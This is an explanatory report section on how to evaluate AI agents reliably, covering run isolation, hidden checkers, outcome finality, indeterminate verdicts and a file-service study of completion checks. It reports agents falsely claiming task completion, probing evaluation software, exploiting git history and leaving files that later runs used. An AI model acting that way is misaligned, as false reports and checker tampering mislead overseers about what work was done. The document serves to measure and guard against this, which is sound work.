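Anything left over from one run can affect the next. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some tasks because it read the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier runs. Leftovers can also make several runs fail for a reason unrelated to the agent, for example by using up memory.

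A reset therefore has to cover more than the task's own files. Jarmak lists caches, installed packages and processes that are still running. Time and memory limits also have to be the same in every run. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the whole system, including its planted fault, before each of three attempts at a task. When the agent's time ran out, the harness froze the system and passed it to the checker.

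The agent should know what counts as success but not be able to read or change the program that checks its work. Otherwise it could pass the check without doing the task. *TeamBench* (2026) runs its checker in a separate container and keeps the expected outputs in a directory the agent cannot read. Agents may still try to inspect the checker. A language model reviewing the InfraBench logs flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, including some attempts to probe the evaluation software.

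The evaluator should store the agent's claim before the check runs, ideally in a field with separate values for "done", "not done" and "unsure". Without the claim, the evaluator can't tell whether a failed run was a false completion or an honest failure. If the evaluator also saves the tool calls, it can check the claim more strictly. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts an overclaim if the agent reports success on an unfinished task or claims an action that has no matching call.

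That paper's checker needs only the saved databases, call log and messages, so an evaluator can regrade old runs after correcting a fault, as with Terminal-Bench. Publishing the logs also lets other people re-examine the results. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of SWE-bench, where outsiders used stored logs to measure the effect of a loophole involving git history after it was discovered.

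### Waiting until the outcome is final

An agent can stop while its last action is still in progress. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) distinguishes two conditions an evaluation has to meet. *Outcome finality* means that no later event can change the result. *Cross-unit separation* means that no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

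They tested both by replaying fixed tool calls, so the agent's actions never varied. A local service accepted a request to write a value and applied it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each delay. Each run ended as soon as the service acknowledged the request.

| When the evaluator checks | Runs marked successful |
|---|---|
| As soon as the run ends | 50 of 200 |
| After the write finishes | 200 of 200 |
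| After cancelling any unfinished write | 50 of 200 |

Checking immediately and cancelling unfinished writes gave the same count, but the other 150 writes succeeded moments after failing the immediate check, whereas cancelling prevented them. The right verdict depends on the task, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether a write must be visible when the agent stops or within a set time, such as a minute.

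In a second test, run A scheduled a write and run B then used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, A's late write replaced the value that B had started with and made B fail. This never happened when the runs had separate storage, or when the evaluator waited for A's write to finish, restored the starting value and confirmed it before starting B. The evaluator has to wait before resetting the value, because otherwise the late write can undo the reset.

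Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays and the shared storage, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. But it does occur, and they cite a UK AI Security Institute report about an agent that left instructions and files, which agents in later runs of the same evaluation found and used. Such runs are not independent, so pass^k no longer has its usual meaning.

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten evaluations. Eight explain clearly what they reset or deliberately keep, but none fully explains how it treats unfinished operations. Two have a partial rule for these operations, six have none, and the other two, τ-bench and ToolSandbox, don't need one because their tools finish each change before returning. One person did the review, and it could not cover unpublished safeguards. They recommend a record of every operation that may still be running,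 with a job number or similar identifier for looking up how it ended.

### Failed checks and repeated checks

If the checker crashes, nobody knows whether the agent completed the task. Jarmak recommends a separate status, "indeterminate", when there is no proof that the checker ran on the right result.

| What happened | Record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The checker read the end state and the condition was not met | Fail | Keep the run |
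| The agent deleted the database that the checker needs | Fail | Keep the run |
| The environment never started properly | Invalid | Reset and run the agent again |
| The checker crashed or timed out | Indeterminate | Check the same saved end state again |
| An operation is still in progress | Unresolved | Wait, or cancel it and confirm the cancellation |

The checker returns the same result whether the agent deleted the database or the database never started, so the evaluator should test the environment just before the agent begins. The evaluator should also report the number of invalid runs. If the hardest tasks crash the environment most often, leaving those runs out makes the agent look better than it is.

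The way missing verdicts are counted can change a result considerably. In *TeamBench*, one agent in a team has to verify the others' work. Among runs with a valid verdict, it accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the deterministic check. If missing verdicts count as rejections, the figure is 22.3%.

Checking one end state 20 times is no substitute for running the agent 20 times, because it measures only the checker's consistency. With a deterministic checker, the repeated checks add no information. They can help when the judge is a language model. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that a majority vote over independent checks of the same result reduces random errors without changing which results the check is meant to accept. If a judge errs at random 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time. The vote doesn't help if the judge misreads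 a certain kind of result every time.

Rechecking after a crash is legitimate if the end state and the checker are unchanged, but rechecking only the failures until they pass is not legitimate. If an unreliable checker passes bad work 10% of the time, rechecking every failure up to three times raises that rate to 34%. Unreliable checks are common enough to matter. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects by Ge and Zhang (2026). Developers reran only 3.2% of automated builds on unchanged code, but 68% of the rerun builds changed outcome.

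### A file service with a deadline

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) applied much of this procedure to a live service that stores copies of files at several sites. The two tasks were to copy a file to a named site and to delete a file from every site. Seven models attempted each task eight times under each set of conditions.

Before each run, an operator set the success condition in what the researchers call a completion contract. A copy succeeded if the number of bytes at the target site matched the file's expected size within 30 seconds. A deletion succeeded if the file's path was gone and no site still held any of its data. A program outside the agent's session read the service's state every three seconds until the deadline, then returned "fulfilled", "violated" or, if it could not read enough evidence, "not determined". In one set of copying runs,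 the researchers delayed each transfer by 35 seconds, so no copy could arrive in time even though every call succeeded.

Some runs used the program only to measure the outcome. In others, the harness also required a "fulfilled" verdict from the program before accepting the agent's report. Without that verdict, the harness waited longer or ran the agent again with the correct target, for up to three cycles.

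| | Copying | Copying with added delay | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the gate:** runs | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Missed the deadline | 23 | 56 | 16 |
| Missed it, but the agent reported completion | 21 | 37 | 12 |
| **With the gate:** runs | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| Accepted as complete | 56 | 53 | 50 |
| Accepted, then contradicted by later readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ended as unverified | 0 | 3 | 0 |

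(The researchers left out six gated deletion runs because the file did not have its two copies in place before the agent began. This is how an evaluator should treat a failed setup.)

In the ordinary copying runs without the gate, agents reported completion 45 times, and 21 of those reports (47%) were false. The gate accepted no false completions by the researchers' measure, but that measure checked the same condition again later. A file with the right size and the wrong contents would have passed both. The gate also gave agents more time. In 29 of the 56 ordinary copying runs, the first attempt failed and the harness confirmed the copy only after a further attempt or a longer wait.

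The logs show what the agent had read back from the service before each of the 21 false reports.

| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| The target, which showed no file | 6 |
| The transfer job's status, which showed only a successful submission | 5 |
| A copy that really arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the folder, not of the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

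The agent failed to check its work in only one of these runs, so a simple reminder to check would have added a new step only in that run. In nine, the agent looked at the wrong evidence, so telling it exactly which value to read might have helped. In six, it had the right evidence and reported success anyway.

The five late copies count as false only because they missed the deadline. (Elsewhere the paper counts four.) Under the deadline used, 23 of the 56 runs failed; 32 would have failed with a limit of 25 seconds, and 20 with a limit of 40 seconds.

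In a separate comparison, the researchers told agents the exact target, condition and deadline. The number of runs that missed the deadline fell from 23 of 56 to 8, but agents still reported completion in 6 of those 8, so their reports could not replace the check.

Two other methods did badly on the same 56 copying runs. The first, which watched for failed calls and service alarms, passed 14 of the 23 failed runs. The second, a judge built on Claude Sonnet 5 that read only the transcript, passed none of the failed runs but did not accept 20 of the 33 successful ones.

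### Two hundred runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 10 tasks, 20 times each. The agent passes 150 of the 200 runs and claims completion in all 150. The 50 failed runs consist of 20 false completions and 30 honest failures. The 20 false completions could all come from two tasks, A and B, or be spread evenly over all ten.

| Runs per task | Concentrated: A and B | Concentrated: the other eight | Spread evenly: all ten |
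|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 7 | 17 | 15 |
| Honest failures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False completions | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Completion claims | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Share of claims that are false | 59% | 0% | 12% |

Across all tasks, false completions make up 40% of failed runs, 12% of completion claims and 10% of all runs in both cases. The agent also says it is done in 17 of 20 runs of every task, so the two cases can't be told apart by counting its claims.

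If all 20 false completions come from A and B, the evaluator should first suspect the check. If it wrongly rejected those 20 results, the agent really passed 17 runs of A and 17 of B, the same as for every other task. Reading a few of the failed runs should settle this. If the check is right, the agent is probably missing some requirement that the two tasks share. Developers can state that requirement more clearly, add a gate for those tasks or give them to a person. Giving them to a person would remove every false completion, but it would also lose the agent's 14 successful runs on those tasks. The 10% rate is also a poor guide to new tasks, since all the false completions come from only two tasks.

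If the 20 false completions are spread evenly across the ten tasks, the cause is more likely something the tasks share, such as the model, the prompt or the way the harness ends a run. Removing any one task would prevent only two false completions. Sorting all 20 by what the agent had read back, as Orzechowski and colleagues did, could show whether one change would address most of them, such as requiring the agent to read the end state before it finishes or adding a gate to every task. After making the change, the evaluator has to run all ten tasks again. With another 200 runs, the evaluator could reliably detect only a large improvement, because detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 470 runs of each version.

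Real counts are rarely this regular. If every run had the same 10% chance of a false completion, about one task in eight would have no false completions in 20 runs, and about one in 23 would have five or more. Four or five on a single task is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to that task, but ten would almost never happen by chance.

### Where the procedure falls short

Some work has no success condition that a program can test. Jarmak's examples include architecture proposals, critiques of an interface and analyses of security threats. Language models can judge such work, but their errors tend to be highest on the criteria that programs can't test. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), one model-based verifier was wrong on 17.0% of criteria about visual presentation and 16.2% of those about accounting logic. An evaluator can still use a program to check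 the testable parts, such as whether a spreadsheet's totals add up, and report the judge's score separately.

Evaluators can't reset live services, for example by unsending an email or restoring another company's website to last week's version. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 5 of the 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions about the open web, were impossible to complete because of obstacles such as broken search engines and checks that the visitor is human. A private copy of the service avoids these problems but may behave differently from the original. Using separate accounts for each run prevents some contamination between runs. If runs can still affect each other, the evaluator has to analyse them as a group.

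Cost limits the number of tasks more than the number of checks. At ShellBench's estimated prices, 200 runs would cost about $38 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $220 with GPT-6 Astra. Checking adds little to this, as the program used by Orzechowski and colleagues needed about 0.2 seconds of processor time per minute of monitoring. Writing and testing a program takes far more work. The programs in *AgentRewind* averaged 379 lines per task.

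The program may also capture only part of what the user wanted. In InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it lasted and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. An evaluator who had written only the first kind of check would have rated the agents far more highly. A check can also fail a run that served the user well. On a τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one, but failed the check. People need to read a sample of both passing and failing runs to find such gaps.
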